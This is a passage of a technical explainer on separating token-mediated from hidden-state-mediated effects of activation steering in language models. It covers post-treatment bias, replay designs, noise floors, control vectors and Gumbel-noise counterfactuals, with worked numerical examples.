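Generated text is a post-treatment mediator because the intervention changes it. When researchers assign a treatment at random, the two groups (or "arms") start out alike on average. If they then keep only the cases with a certain value of something the treatment has changed, the remaining groups can be quite different from each other. Statisticians call the resulting error post-treatment bias.

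### A false effect of −0.14

Suppose a model gets a pleasant prompt half the time and a bleak one otherwise. It writes either "bright" or "grey" and then chooses between options A and B. Steering makes "bright" more likely after both kinds of prompt, but the later choice depends only on the prompt, so steering has no effect on it by either route. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Prompt | Writes "bright", unsteered | Writes "bright", steered | Chooses A, in either arm |
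| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasant | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Bleak | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Over all runs, the model chooses A half the time in both arms. Among the unsteered runs that wrote "bright", 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 80% had a pleasant prompt, so the rate of A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Among the steered runs that wrote "bright", only 1.0/(1.0 + 0.6) = 62.5% had a pleasant prompt, so the rate is 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.60. The difference of −0.14 comes only from the different mix of prompts, but it could be mistaken for a hidden-state effect. The mix differs because the steered model also writes "bright" after most bleak prompts, which makes the word weaker evidence that the prompt was pleasant.

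In the runs where the model wrote "grey", the rate of A is also lower with steering, at 0.10 compared with 0.26 without it. So steering seems to lower the rate of A whichever word the model wrote, although its total effect is exactly zero.

Linear regression gives the same wrong answer. Regressing the choice on both steering and the word gives a coefficient of about −0.15 for steering and +0.49 for "bright". Steering raises the share of "bright" from 0.5 to 0.8, and 0.3 × 0.49 is about 0.15. A standard mediation analysis would therefore give a token-mediated effect of +0.15 and a hidden-state-mediated effect of −0.15, which cancel. Neither effect exists, and collecting more runs would narrow the error bars without correcting the estimates.

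Controlling for the word causes bias even though the word has no influence on the choice in this example. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows that a third variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome, as the prompt does here, is enough to cause this bias. The bias can go in either direction and be of any size.

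Montgomery and colleagues demonstrate the problem in an experiment with 1,182 respondents. Everyone read a short biography of a Colorado judge, and a randomly chosen group also learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court pick. The news lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. When they controlled for how far respondents placed the judge from their own politics, the effect shrank to −0.057 and was no longer statistically significant. Among people who placed her close to themselves, the estimated effect was +0.257, and among the rest it was −0.460. The news had made people see the judge as more conservative, so those who placed her close to themselves were more conservative in the treated group than in the control group. The subgroup comparisons therefore mixed the effect of the news with a difference in respondents' own politics.

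This is an easy mistake to make. Of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 conditioned on something the treatment could have changed. Researchers often do this for the same reason as with text. They control for a variable on the suspected causal path to see whether the effect disappears. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) describe this practice in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* and warn that it can bias the estimate.

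### When fixing the text is safe

Comparing runs with the same text is safe if the experimenter feeds the model the same prompt and every token of the same text from the start of the intervention to the measurement, once with the intervention on and once with it off. Both arms then have the same prompts, because the experimenter decides which runs contain the text. It's also fine to average over many prompts after comparing the runs for each one. The −0.14 came from pooling the prompts before making the comparison.

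If the steering is off when the outcome is measured, imposing a text also lets us identify the effect's route. *Supplemental Information for Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (Acharya et al., 2016) defines a set of variables as completely mediating a treatment's effect if the treatment can't affect the outcome once those variables are fixed. Text and cache together meet this definition, so any effect that remains when the text is fixed must go through the cache.

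Survey researchers use a similar method. In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018), the experimenter either gives respondents information about a possible mediator or withholds it, which makes it possible to estimate a controlled direct effect under weaker assumptions than the usual methods require. Imposing a text on a model controls the mediator more precisely, because a respondent may disbelieve or misread the information, while the model's input contains exactly the tokens the experimenter put there.

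Selecting runs can also work, but only when they have the same prompt and the same complete text, and the random numbers behind the later choice are independent of those behind the text. Comparing such runs is as good as imposing the text because they can differ only in the intervention, whereas two people who give the same answer may also differ in ways nobody measured. In the example, comparing "bright" runs separately for each kind of prompt gives 0.9 against 0.9 and 0.1 against 0.1, which correctly shows no effect.

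Long texts from the two arms almost never match. If the arms agree on each token 70% of the time, the chance that both write the same 50 tokens is about 1 in 55 million. Matching only the first word is still a fair comparison within one prompt, but the remaining words can differ, so it no longer isolates the cache's effect.

Adjusting for a post-treatment variable sometimes makes sense. Rosenbaum (1984) says in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment* that it may be advisable in observational studies if the variable is a plausible stand-in for something important that nobody recorded before treatment. For example, test scores from the second year of high school might stand in for scores from before high school. He adds that researchers will typically need to check how their conclusions change under different assumptions about the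 treatment's effect on the stand-in. Someone with archived transcripts and no record of the prompts might be in this position, but an experimenter who runs the model knows the exact prompt and doesn't need a stand-in.

### Similar text is not the same text

Because exact matches are so rare, an analyst might instead compare runs with similar texts, such as those with the same sentiment score. This can be misleading even with a single prompt.

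Suppose the model writes a cheerful sentence about either the weather or money, then chooses between a safe bet and a risky one. Both sentences get the same sentiment score. With or without steering, the model takes the risky bet 30% of the time after the weather sentence and 70% of the time after the money sentence. Steering changes only the topic, raising the share of money sentences from 25% to 75%. Among runs with the same sentiment score, the model therefore takes the risky bet 40% of the time without steering and 60% of the time with it. All of this difference is token-mediated, but an analyst who thinks that matching on the score holds the text constant will attribute it to the cache.

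*Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) defines overadjustment bias as control for an intermediate variable on the causal path or for a "descending proxy" of one. A sentiment score is a descending proxy because the analyst computes it from the text, so controlling for it is overadjustment.

Also controlling for the topic in the regression doesn't generally fix this. Steering affects the topic, and the topic can affect both the score, which is the supposed mediator, and the choice. Statisticians call this exposure-induced confounding. *Controlled and natural direct effects under exposure-induced confounding* (Benkeser, Díaz and Carone, 2021) explains that natural effects are not identifiable under it, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine them without further assumptions.

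*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma that arises with much richer summaries of the text, though it studies a different question. Its method steers models to produce texts that differ in one feature, so that researchers can measure, for example, how civil readers find them. Steering also changes other features of the text, so the method controls for embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text's content. A sufficiently detailed embedding reveals whether the text came from a steered model, so no steered text has a comparable unsteered one. A less detailed embedding leaves comparable texts but misses some of the unwanted differences.

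Their solution is to remove information about the steered feature from the embedding before using it as a control, which consistently reduced the error in simulations. This suits their question because the text is their treatment and they want to keep the effect of the steered feature. The same procedure would fail if the text were the mediator, because the steered feature is part of what the tokens carry. Removing it from the control would cause that part of the token-mediated effect to be counted as hidden-state-mediated.

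### Dropping incoherent outputs

Steering that is too strong can make a model repeat itself or write nonsense. Discarding those runs can make the comparison misleading, because whether a text is coherent is also a result of the treatment.

In the earlier example with pleasant and bleak prompts, steering might garble half the texts after bleak prompts and none after pleasant ones, while unsteered texts are always fine. If the analyst drops the garbled runs, two thirds of the remaining steered runs have a pleasant prompt. The rate of A across these remaining runs is 0.63, against 0.50 without steering, so dropping the garbled runs has created an effect of +0.13.

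The comparison can be biased even if both arms have the same drop-out rate. Suppose each arm loses 10% of its runs, but the unsteered arm loses them only after pleasant prompts and the steered arm only after bleak ones. The outcome rates among the remaining runs are then 0.46 and 0.54. Montgomery and colleagues make the same point about survey respondents who fail an attention check: different kinds of people may fail in each arm even if the failure rates are equal.

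Feldman and colleagues have another language model rate each steered text for coherence from 0 to 3, and they average the ratings by layer after removing invalid texts. They use these averages to choose features to steer, and removing texts does less harm for that purpose than it would for estimating an effect. Still, if steering at one layer produces more invalid texts than steering at another, the two layers' averages come from differently selected texts.

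It is better to keep every run. The model assigns a probability to option A even after a garbled text, so the outcome is still defined, and the analyst can report the rate of garbling separately. The estimate will include the influence of garbled text, which is part of what steering at that strength does. Weaker steering is the better way to study effects on coherent text.

Researchers can also choose prompts by something measured without the treatment, such as how often an unsteered model writes coherently after them. In experiments on people, asking about an attitude before the treatment can prime respondents to react differently to it, as Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. A model in a fresh run has no memory of earlier runs, so researchers can measure anything they like in separate unsteered runs and choose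 the prompts before starting the experiment.

### A valid comparison can still answer a different question

Even an unbiased comparison at one text gives only a controlled direct effect. Averaging these effects over several texts doesn't necessarily give the natural direct effect, because the average depends on how much weight each text gets.

In the single-prompt example of "The morning was", the steered cache added 0.2 to the probability of option A after "bright" and 0.1 after "grey", and steering raised the share of "bright" from 40% to 80%. Suppose an analyst pairs each unsteered run with a random steered run and keeps the pairs in which both wrote the same word. The chance of a "bright" pair is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the chance of a "grey" pair is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The average effect over these pairs is:

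(0.32 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 0.1) / 0.44 ≈ 0.17

Weighting by the unsteered model's word frequencies would give the natural direct effect of 0.14, and weighting by the steered model's would give the total direct effect of 0.18. The matched pairs give neither, because they put the most weight on texts that both models write often, and there's no obvious reason to care about that mixture.

### Texts that one arm would almost never write

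In the pleasant/bleak example, the steered model never writes "grey" after a pleasant prompt. A fifth of the unsteered runs with pleasant prompts contain "grey", so no steered run can match them. Matching has to leave these runs out, and a regression has to extrapolate from other cases. An experimenter can avoid this problem by feeding "grey" into the steered model's text.

This lack of overlap is normal with long texts. If steering makes each token of a 100-token text 10% less likely, the whole text becomes about 38,000 times less likely. Reweighting the steered runs to match the distribution of unsteered texts would then count a steered run that produced this text about 38,000 times, so a few such runs would determine the result.

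Imposing the text solves the estimation problem, but the steered model's later choice may partly be a reaction to words it would hardly ever write. This problem is probably small if steering makes every token slightly less likely, but it may be larger if steering makes one token 38,000 times less likely, even when the total reduction in probability is the same. So researchers should check the probability of each token in both arms, not only that of the whole text.

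They can also estimate the hidden-state effect twice, once over unsteered texts and once over steered ones. If the two estimates are close, mismatched texts probably aren't responsible for much of either. If the effect appears only in texts with a very improbable token, it is weak evidence about ordinary steered conversations. Having imposed the same texts on the same prompts in both arms, they could drop such texts from both without causing post-treatment bias. But the average would then cover only part of what the unsteered model writes, so it would no longer be the natural direct effect.

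### Mediation by regression: steering and abstention

Researchers use regression to divide up the effect of steering. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied whether a model declines to answer because it lacks confidence. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They built a steering vector from the difference in activations between questions where the model had high confidence and questions where it had low confidence, and tested it on 500 other questions at strengths from −2 to 2.

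Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence steering to 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering. Because the experimenters set the steering, estimating this total effect requires no assumptions about mediators.

They then proposed two mediators. The first, M₁, is the shift in confidence. It measures how much steering raised the probability of the best answer, minus how much it raised the probability of abstaining, compared with the same question unsteered. The second, M₂, is meant to capture a change in the model's policy for turning confidence into a decision. They fitted one curve relating abstention to the probability of the best answer without steering and another with steering, and took the gap between the two curves at each trial's confidence. With X as the steering strength, they estimated how X changes each mediator (a₁ and a₂) and then fitted:

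log-odds of abstaining = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

The estimated effect through confidence (a₁b₁) was −0.55, the estimated effect through policy (a₂b₂) was −0.22, and the direct effect (c′) was −0.32. The total effect was −0.82. Kumaran and colleagues report that confidence accounts for 67.1% of the total and policy for 26.2%.

The parts add up to about 132% of the total. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the log-odds scale and say the relative contributions remain interpretable. But they also say the two mediators together account for 93.3% of the effect, which is hard to reconcile with a direct effect equal to 39% of it. Coefficients in a logistic regression can grow just because the model includes another predictor that explains some of the outcome, so dividing a coefficient from one model by the total from another doesn't give a true share of the effect.

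These products are causal effects only if the regression accounts for everything else that influences both a mediator and abstention. The paper instead assumes no unmeasured confounding between steering and abstention, which the experimenters had already guaranteed by setting the steering. It also assumes that the shift in confidence comes before the decision to abstain.

That second assumption is doubtful. The confidence values are rescaled probabilities of the possible next tokens, and the model picks the most probable one. It therefore abstains exactly when the fifth option is more probable than the most probable answer. M₁ is the change in the gap between those two probabilities, so it is closer to a finer measure of the decision than to a cause of it. Holding all five probabilities at their unsteered values would always produce the unsteered answer, so confidence would explain 100% of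 the effect by construction. The policy mediator has a related problem. The model always picks the most probable option, but the fitted curve can still shift because it leaves out the probability of abstaining.

Kumaran and colleagues apply a stricter standard in a later experiment in the same paper, where they told GPT-4o to abstain below a given confidence threshold. They found that confidence measured after this instruction already reflected the decision, and called it "post-decisional". They therefore used confidence from an earlier run without the abstention option. The confidence in M₁ comes from steered runs that include the abstention option, so the same objection seems to apply.

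Their main defence against confounding is that M₁ measures a change within each question. This removes stable differences between questions from the mediator but not from the outcome. Without steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstention had 0.25, a gap of 0.12. An M₁ of −0.2 makes the model abstain on a question with that gap, but not on one with a starting gap of 0.30. The regression includes M₁ but not the starting gap. Two trials with the same M₁ and different steering strengths will often involve questions that respond differently to steering, and these questions may also have different starting gaps. If they do, holding M₁ fixed compares unlike questions, just as holding "bright" fixed compared unlike prompts.

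Kumaran and colleagues recognise part of this problem in their supplement, where they note that easier questions might both shift more under steering and lead to fewer abstentions. When they added a measure of difficulty, the share for confidence was 71.0%, or 70.5% with a measure based on Gemma's own accuracy. This is decent evidence that difficulty isn't producing the result. But difficulty is not the same as the starting gap, and controlling for difficulty cannot make M₁ a separate event that happens before the choice.

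None of these shares measure an effect through generated text. The model answered with a single token, so it wrote no text between the steering and the decision, and the whole effect ran through hidden states.

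## How is the separation carried out on a real model?

Separating the two routes takes a model whose activations researchers can edit, a set of prompts, and a question to ask once the intervention is over. The procedure has six steps:

1. For each prompt, let the model write one response with the intervention off and one with it on. Save both as lists of tokens, because converting ordinary text back into tokens can split words differently.
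2. Clear the cache. Replay each response after its own prompt twice, once with the intervention off and once with it on. This gives four caches.
3. Switch the intervention off, append the same question to each cache and record the outcome.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for several responses per prompt. Average each of the four cells within a prompt, then over prompts.
5. Compute the total effect, the two natural effects and the interaction from the four means.
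6. Draw a new set of prompts at random from the original ones, of the same size and with repeats allowed, and recompute the effects. After a thousand or more such draws, the middle 95% of the values gives a confidence interval for each effect.

In step 6, each prompt's four cells have to stay together. Berg and Kaiser resample whole conversations for this reason, and pairing made the estimate much more precise in one of their checks. They asked OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whether its surroundings were indoor or outdoor, and measured the log-odds of "indoor" in nats (one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7). The average was 0.08 without steering (95% interval −0.69 to 0.83) and 0.75 with steering toward "indoor" (−0.03 to 1.53), so the intervals overlapped heavily. But the average change within a conversation was 0.68, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.74.

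The natural direct effect benefits from this pairing because both of its cells use the same text. The natural indirect effect compares two different texts, so it will usually be noisier and need more responses per prompt.

### Two designs and the cells they fill

In Berg and Kaiser's main experiment, a model "visits" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each. On every visit it writes a few sentences about being there. The experimenters steer the model during visits to one zone, chosen at random, but not during visits to the other. The model then has to name the zone it would continue in, with steering off. The outcome is the choice margin, the log-probability of the steered zone's name minus that of the other zone's name.

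Berg and Kaiser's first design compares the cache kept from steered generation with one rebuilt from the same text without steering. This gives Y(1, W(1)) − Y(0, W(1)), the total direct effect. In their second design, the model writes everything unsteered, and steering is on only during replay, at the positions of one zone's visits. This gives Y(1, W(0)) − Y(0, W(0)), the natural direct effect. They call both effects the "hidden-state channel", but the two can differ (they were 0.18 and 0.14 in the bright/grey example). The difference is the interaction, which can be estimated by running both designs under matched conditions.

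A study can leave out one cell if it doesn't need every effect:

| Cell left out | Can still estimate | Cannot estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steered text, unsteered cache | total effect, natural direct effect | natural indirect effect, interaction |
| Unsteered text, steered cache | total effect, natural indirect effect | natural direct effect, interaction |
| Steered text, steered cache | both natural effects | total effect, interaction |
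| Unsteered text, unsteered cache | total direct and total indirect effects | total effect, natural effects, interaction |

Sometimes a cell's mean can be known from the design without measuring it. Berg and Kaiser choose the steered zone at random, so an unsteered model should not favour it on average, and the mean of Y(0, W(0)) should be zero. They still measure Y(0, W(0)) in each session, because subtracting this baseline removes noise.

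Skipping a cell saves little computing time. Suppose a study has two arms, each with 200 prompts and five 300-token responses per prompt. Generating these 2,000 responses takes 600,000 forward passes, one per token. Replaying each response twice takes 4,000 passes, because a single pass can process a whole text in parallel, so leaving out one cell would save 1,000 passes. Each replay pass can include the final question, as long as the steering is off at the question's positions. Answers of several tokens may need an extra short pass for each option.

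Testing another steering strength on the unsteered texts takes another 1,000 passes, but testing it on steered texts requires generating new ones, which takes another 300,000.

### Choosing the outcome

Berg and Kaiser publish a session in which replaying the text with steering raised the choice margin from 1.78 to 3.53 nats. Considering only the two zones, the probability of Zone W6 rose from 86% to 97%. The model chose W6 both times, so recording only the choice would have shown no effect. If the margin had started at −0.875, the same shift of 1.75 nats would have raised the probability from 29% to 71% and changed the choice.

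Recording only the chosen token can also distort the estimated share of the effect that goes through each route. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, an edit made before a numerical answer changed the answer from 17 to 15, although both runs began with the digit 1. Swapping the cached entries of two layers between the runs moved the log-odds of 7 against 5 by about 68% of the difference between the runs, in either direction. Putting the unedited entries into the edited run restored the answer 17, but putting the edited entries into the unedited run didn't produce 15. If only the answer were recorded, these two layers would therefore seem to carry the whole effect in the first case and none of it in the second.

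Log-odds compare only two answers, so they do not show probability moving to a third. The same edit raised the log-odds of 17 against 23 by 0.40 nats while the probability of 17 fell from 0.60 to 0.49. Most of the lost probability went to 15. Researchers who use a choice margin should also report the two options' combined probability.

Some behaviour, such as how hostile a reply is, can't be measured from a single token. The model then has to write a continuation from each of the four caches, and a person or another model rates each one. With 100-token continuations, the example study would need another 400,000 passes. The continuations also add sampling noise. The ratings should cover only what the model writes after the steering ends, because the steered passage is the mediator and its tone cannot serve as the outcome. Berg and Kaiser had another model rate the emotional tone of the steered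 passages, but they used these ratings to check that steering had changed the text.

### Shares depend on the scale

Suppose the steered text adds 3 nats to a choice margin that starts at zero, the steered cache also adds 3, and together they add 6. On the log-odds scale, each route accounts for half of the effect and there is no interaction. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50 with neither, 0.95 with either one alone, and 0.998 with both. On the probability scale, each natural effect is 91% of the total and the interaction is −82%, because the probability can't rise much further once either route has raised it to 0.95.

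Effects on log-odds, like differences in probability, keep the same size and only change sign if we look at option B instead of option A. Log-odds are suited to testing whether two influences combine in the model's scores, while probabilities are suited to measuring how often users will see a different choice. The scale makes little difference in the bright/grey example, where the natural indirect effect is 40% of the total in probabilities and 36% in average log-odds. It can matter a great deal when probabilities are near 0 or 1, so it's best to report the four means on both scales.

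Any share becomes unstable if the total effect is close to zero, which can happen when the routes have opposing effects. Random steering may also have some effect, so a study may need to correct for it. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) makes such a correction when testing whether directions that control a model's answers to sums in text also control its answers to sums in images. It subtracts the success rate of random directions from both the success rate of the text directions and that of directions learned on images, then divides the first result by the second. The score was 53% when the operation stayed the same. It can exceed 100% if the text directions work better than the image directions, so it measures performance relative to a reference and isn't a fraction of a whole. A study of steering could subtract a random baseline in the same way,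 but should then make clear whether its shares are fractions of a whole.

### Where, when and how strongly to steer

The steered replay has to steer exactly the positions that the original run steered. If steering was on while the model read the prompt, the replay must steer the prompt too, or it will build a different cache. The last token of the response is also easy to get wrong, because the model has sampled it but not yet processed it when generation stops. If the experimenter turns steering off at that point, the last token's cache entries are computed without steering, and the replay must leave that token unsteered as well.

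Steering also affects positions outside the steered span. In Berg and Kaiser's sessions, visits to the steered zone alter the entries of later visits to the other zone. The choice margin therefore compares a zone that the model processed under steering with one that steering could affect only indirectly.

Steering should be off from the first token of the readout question. Otherwise, the fixed-text comparison includes steering's immediate effect on the answer in the hidden-state effect, even if nothing has persisted from the earlier text. A study can also measure the outcome with steering on and off during readout to see how much this immediate effect adds.

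Berg and Kaiser tested a range of steering strengths, or doses, on each model. A dose passed if at least 75% of the model's replies stayed coherent, by a simple rule that flags very short or repetitive text, and if it also shifted the text itself. They checked for this shift by running the steered text through the unsteered model and seeing whether its activations had moved along the steering direction. They kept the strongest dose that passed both tests with positive and negative steering, or the strongest coherent dose if the text never shifted enough. Setting the dose in advance reduces the temptation to drop incoherent runs later, which can bias the comparison. But the resulting "full dose" ranged from 15% of the typical size of the residual stream in Gemma-3-27B to 70% in Mistral-Small-24B, so the same dose on this scale can disturb different models by different amounts.

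### How much does the outcome move when nothing changes?

Replaying an unsteered text twice without steering should give the same outcome. Any difference between the two replays is the noise floor, and a hidden-state effect of similar size could be due to rounding error.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a maths benchmark had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these setups in BF16, a 16-bit format coarser than FP16, and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. In one example, two runs produced the same tokens up to a point and then diverged. At that point, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. Rounding alone had shifted the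 log-odds between the two words by about 0.12 nats. This shift may be unusually large, because Yuan and colleagues chose the example for its divergence, but it is a reason to distrust a hidden-state effect of 0.1 nats measured in BF16.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) identifies batch size as a less obvious source of such differences. Many GPU routines return identical results for the same input in the same batch, but add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the sampling. The paper discusses servers that mix requests from many users, but a replay script can create the same problem by processing steered texts in batches of 32 and unsteered ones in a leftover batch of 7. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that different GPU models can also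 use different routines, so both arms should run on the same hardware.

Researchers also can't assume that rounding errors average out. Chodavarapu and Xu found that generation with a cache was more accurate than generation without one in 8 of 9 conditions, and they take this as evidence of a systematic difference. Such a difference could affect Berg and Kaiser's first design, which compares a cache built during generation with one rebuilt afterwards. Their sessions at a dose of zero are a good baseline, because the two caches then differ only in how the model built them.

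Some implementation checks have an exact expected result. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, the experimenters copied a run's own cached entries back into it and confirmed that nothing changed. They also checked that their edit altered only the cached entries it could reach. They used 32-bit arithmetic, and in one set of tests they labelled effects of up to 0.05 nats "unresolved". This threshold keeps readers from overinterpreting tiny shifts, but it was a reporting rule, not a test of statistical significance.

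### Would another vector do the same?

Any strong disturbance might change a model's choice, whatever its direction. Berg and Kaiser therefore repeat their fixed-text experiment with 24 random directions, scaled to the same norm as the valence vector. If the valence vector were no different from a random one, it would have a 1 in 25 chance of producing a larger effect than all 24.

This is a fairly lenient test, because a random direction is unlikely to correspond to anything the model represents. They also built vectors for three unrelated contrasts (indoor/outdoor, large/small and fast/slow) with the same general method and norm. Controls like these need to be checked too, because steering Llama-3.1-8B toward "indoor" lowered the log-odds of answering "indoor" by 5.68 nats. That vector still tests whether a strong, structured disturbance affects the choice, but its label is misleading in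 this model.

A control intervention must change the residual stream by the same amount as the intervention being tested. *When Every Choice Is Correct* first compared its chosen neuron with 100 others whose output weights had the same norm. But switching off a neuron removes its activation times those weights, so neurons with equal norms can still produce changes of very different sizes. When a later test matched the size of the change itself, the chosen neuron moved the log-odds by 0.64 nats on average in the original prompts, compared with 0.06 for its control.

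Another check is to reverse the sign of the steering vector. If the vector carries a preference, the choice should move in the opposite direction, whereas a general aversion to disturbed text would move it the same way both times. Berg and Kaiser also reverse the question, asking which zone the model would avoid. Suppose steering adds p nats through preference and n nats by making the zone's name more likely in any answer. The margin then changes by n + p when the question is where to continue and by n − p when it is what to avoid. Half the difference between these changes is p, which removes the naming bias.

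Steering might also damage the model's memory of the text. The tokens are the same in both arms, but the model can read them only through the cache. To test this, Berg and Kaiser switched the steering off, asked the model to repeat its first passage about a zone word for word, and counted the character edits needed to correct the answer. Some models recited a later passage instead, so Berg and Kaiser also scored each answer against the closest of the six passages. Recall stayed broadly stable in five of the seven models and worsened at high doses in Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. In those two, part of a hidden-state effect could come from memory loss. A model that recalls the passage well may still interpret it differently, but a hidden-state effect is supposed to include changes in interpretation.

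### Reusing the random draws

Independent draws for the steered and unsteered texts can estimate average effects, but using the same random numbers for both can make the estimates more precise. In the bright/grey example with an unsteered cache, changing "grey" to "bright" raises the probability of option A by 0.3. With independent draws, the difference between paired runs has a variance of 0.036. If one random number determines the word in both runs, the variance is 0.0216, so 60 pairs give the same precision as 100 independent pairs. The gain is probably smaller for long responses, because the same random numbers soon apply to different sentences. The draws that determine the outcome must still be independent of those that generate the text.

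Sharing randomness also lets us ask what a particular response would have been if the steering had been on. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from asking what a steered model tends to write. That paper and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) independently proposed the same method, which separates the model's probabilities from the randomness in sampling.

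At each step, the sampler draws an independent noise value u(v) for every token v in the vocabulary. Each value comes from a Gumbel distribution, which one can produce by taking a uniform random number r between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln r). The sampler then picks the token with the largest score:

score of v = ln p(v) + u(v)

This sampling method is equivalent to a race in which each token v has an exponentially distributed finishing time with mean 1/p(v). Token v wins with probability p(v), so the text has the same distribution as under ordinary sampling. Rerunning the prompt with steering on and the same noise at each step produces the steered counterpart of a particular unsteered response.

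Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every step, which takes much less memory than saving a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. In their experiments, they change a token instead of the activations. The second run starts partway through the response, so resetting the seed would put the generator at the wrong step. In an illustration, a model names blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. When they replace "blue" with "purple" and keep the same noise, the response keeps its structure and mentions lavender.

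The construction has counterfactual stability, which means that when the noise is held fixed, another token can replace the original only if its probability has grown relative to the original's. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, and the model draws A. If an intervention changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the model must still draw A with the same noise, because A's score has risen and B's has fallen. Chatzi and colleagues note that this guarantee can fail under top-k or top-p sampling, which exclude unlikely tokens before the draw.

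### Different samplers, different counterfactuals

Stability is a property of this particular sampler, and other samplers can produce the same probabilities without it. Suppose steering changes the probabilities of three words as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | "bright" | "grey" | "wet" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Steered | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

One simple sampler lays the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the word where a single random number falls. An unsteered run produces "grey" if the number is between 0.2 and 0.6. With steering, "bright" covers that whole range, so every "grey" run would have produced "bright". Half of the "wet" runs would have produced "grey", even though steering leaves those two words as likely as each other. With a sampler that uses Gumbel noise, half of the "grey" runs stay "grey" and half become "bright",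 and none of the "wet" runs become "grey". Both samplers give the probabilities in the table, so we can't determine from ordinary runs, however many we do, which account of the individual responses is right.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and defend Gumbel noise mainly because it is simple and has long been used in models of human choice. A researcher can make the answer well defined by recording which sampler the program used, but the answer still depends on a software detail that does not affect the model's average behavior.

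If nobody recorded the sampling noise, we can draw noise values that would have produced the observed text. Ravfogel and colleagues used this "hindsight" sampling to compare responses before and after steering and other changes to a model. Interventions meant to change gender also altered unrelated completions. This is useful evidence of side effects, though a single changed token early on can alter everything after it.

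*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos et al., 2026) uses recovered noise to write improved versions of student essays that stay close to the originals. It first draws noise for the observed token that lifts its score above every other token's raw score, then draws noise for the other tokens that keeps them below it. This always reproduces the original text, but the values don't follow the exact distribution of the noise given that text. The method also multiplies the noise by an adjustable factor to control how similar the new essay is to the original. Both choices are reasonable for rewriting essays but would be a mistake for estimating effects, because the method would no longer produce each new text as often as the model itself would.

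Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object to token-level counterfactuals altogether. In their example, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual is what it would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 means facing the animal. Reusing the noise makes "2" more likely, so the cautious choice with the bear makes a reckless choice with the lion more likely. They propose classifying the action first, for instance as cautious or courageous, and carrying that category over to the new situation.

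The objection is serious if the researcher wants to know what a particular long response would have been. Once the steered text departs from the original, the noise at step 50 favours a word from a different sentence. Classifying actions avoids this but makes the answer depend on the categories the researcher chooses. Neither problem affects the average effects of text and cache. Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactuals average out to the ordinary effect of the intervention. Counterfactuals from Gumbel noise do too, if the researcher records the noise or recovers it exactly.

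## What counts as token-mediated when the response has many steps?

In a response of several hundred tokens, an intervention can change the text at each token, either through earlier tokens or through the cache. To measure how much of the effect is token-mediated, a researcher first has to choose which tokens count as the mediator. That choice can change the token-mediated share from less than half of the effect to all of it, even though the model's behavior is the same.

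### A two-token example

Suppose a model writes two tokens, each of which is 0 or 1. An intervention at step one, while the model processes the last token of the prompt, raises the chance that the first token is 1 from 0.4 to 0.8. It also alters the cached entries for that position. The second token is 1 with probability 0.2, plus 0.4 if the first token is 1, plus 0.2 if the cache is altered. (The numbers are invented.)

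The outcome is the second token, which is 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36 without the intervention and 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.72 with it. The total effect is the difference, 0.36.

If only the first token is the mediator, the token-mediated effect is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The other 0.20 is mediated by the cache, and there is no interaction because the altered cache adds 0.2 after either first token. If both tokens are the mediator, fixing the text also fixes the outcome, so the cache has no separate effect and all 0.36 is token-mediated.

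This can happen even when the second mediator does not include the outcome. Suppose the model then answers a question, and picks option A exactly when the second token is 1. An experimenter who replays both tokens without the intervention will again find the full effect of 0.36, and with the text held fixed, the altered cache will again make no difference to the answer. Yet 0.20 of the effect exists only because the altered cache changed the second token.

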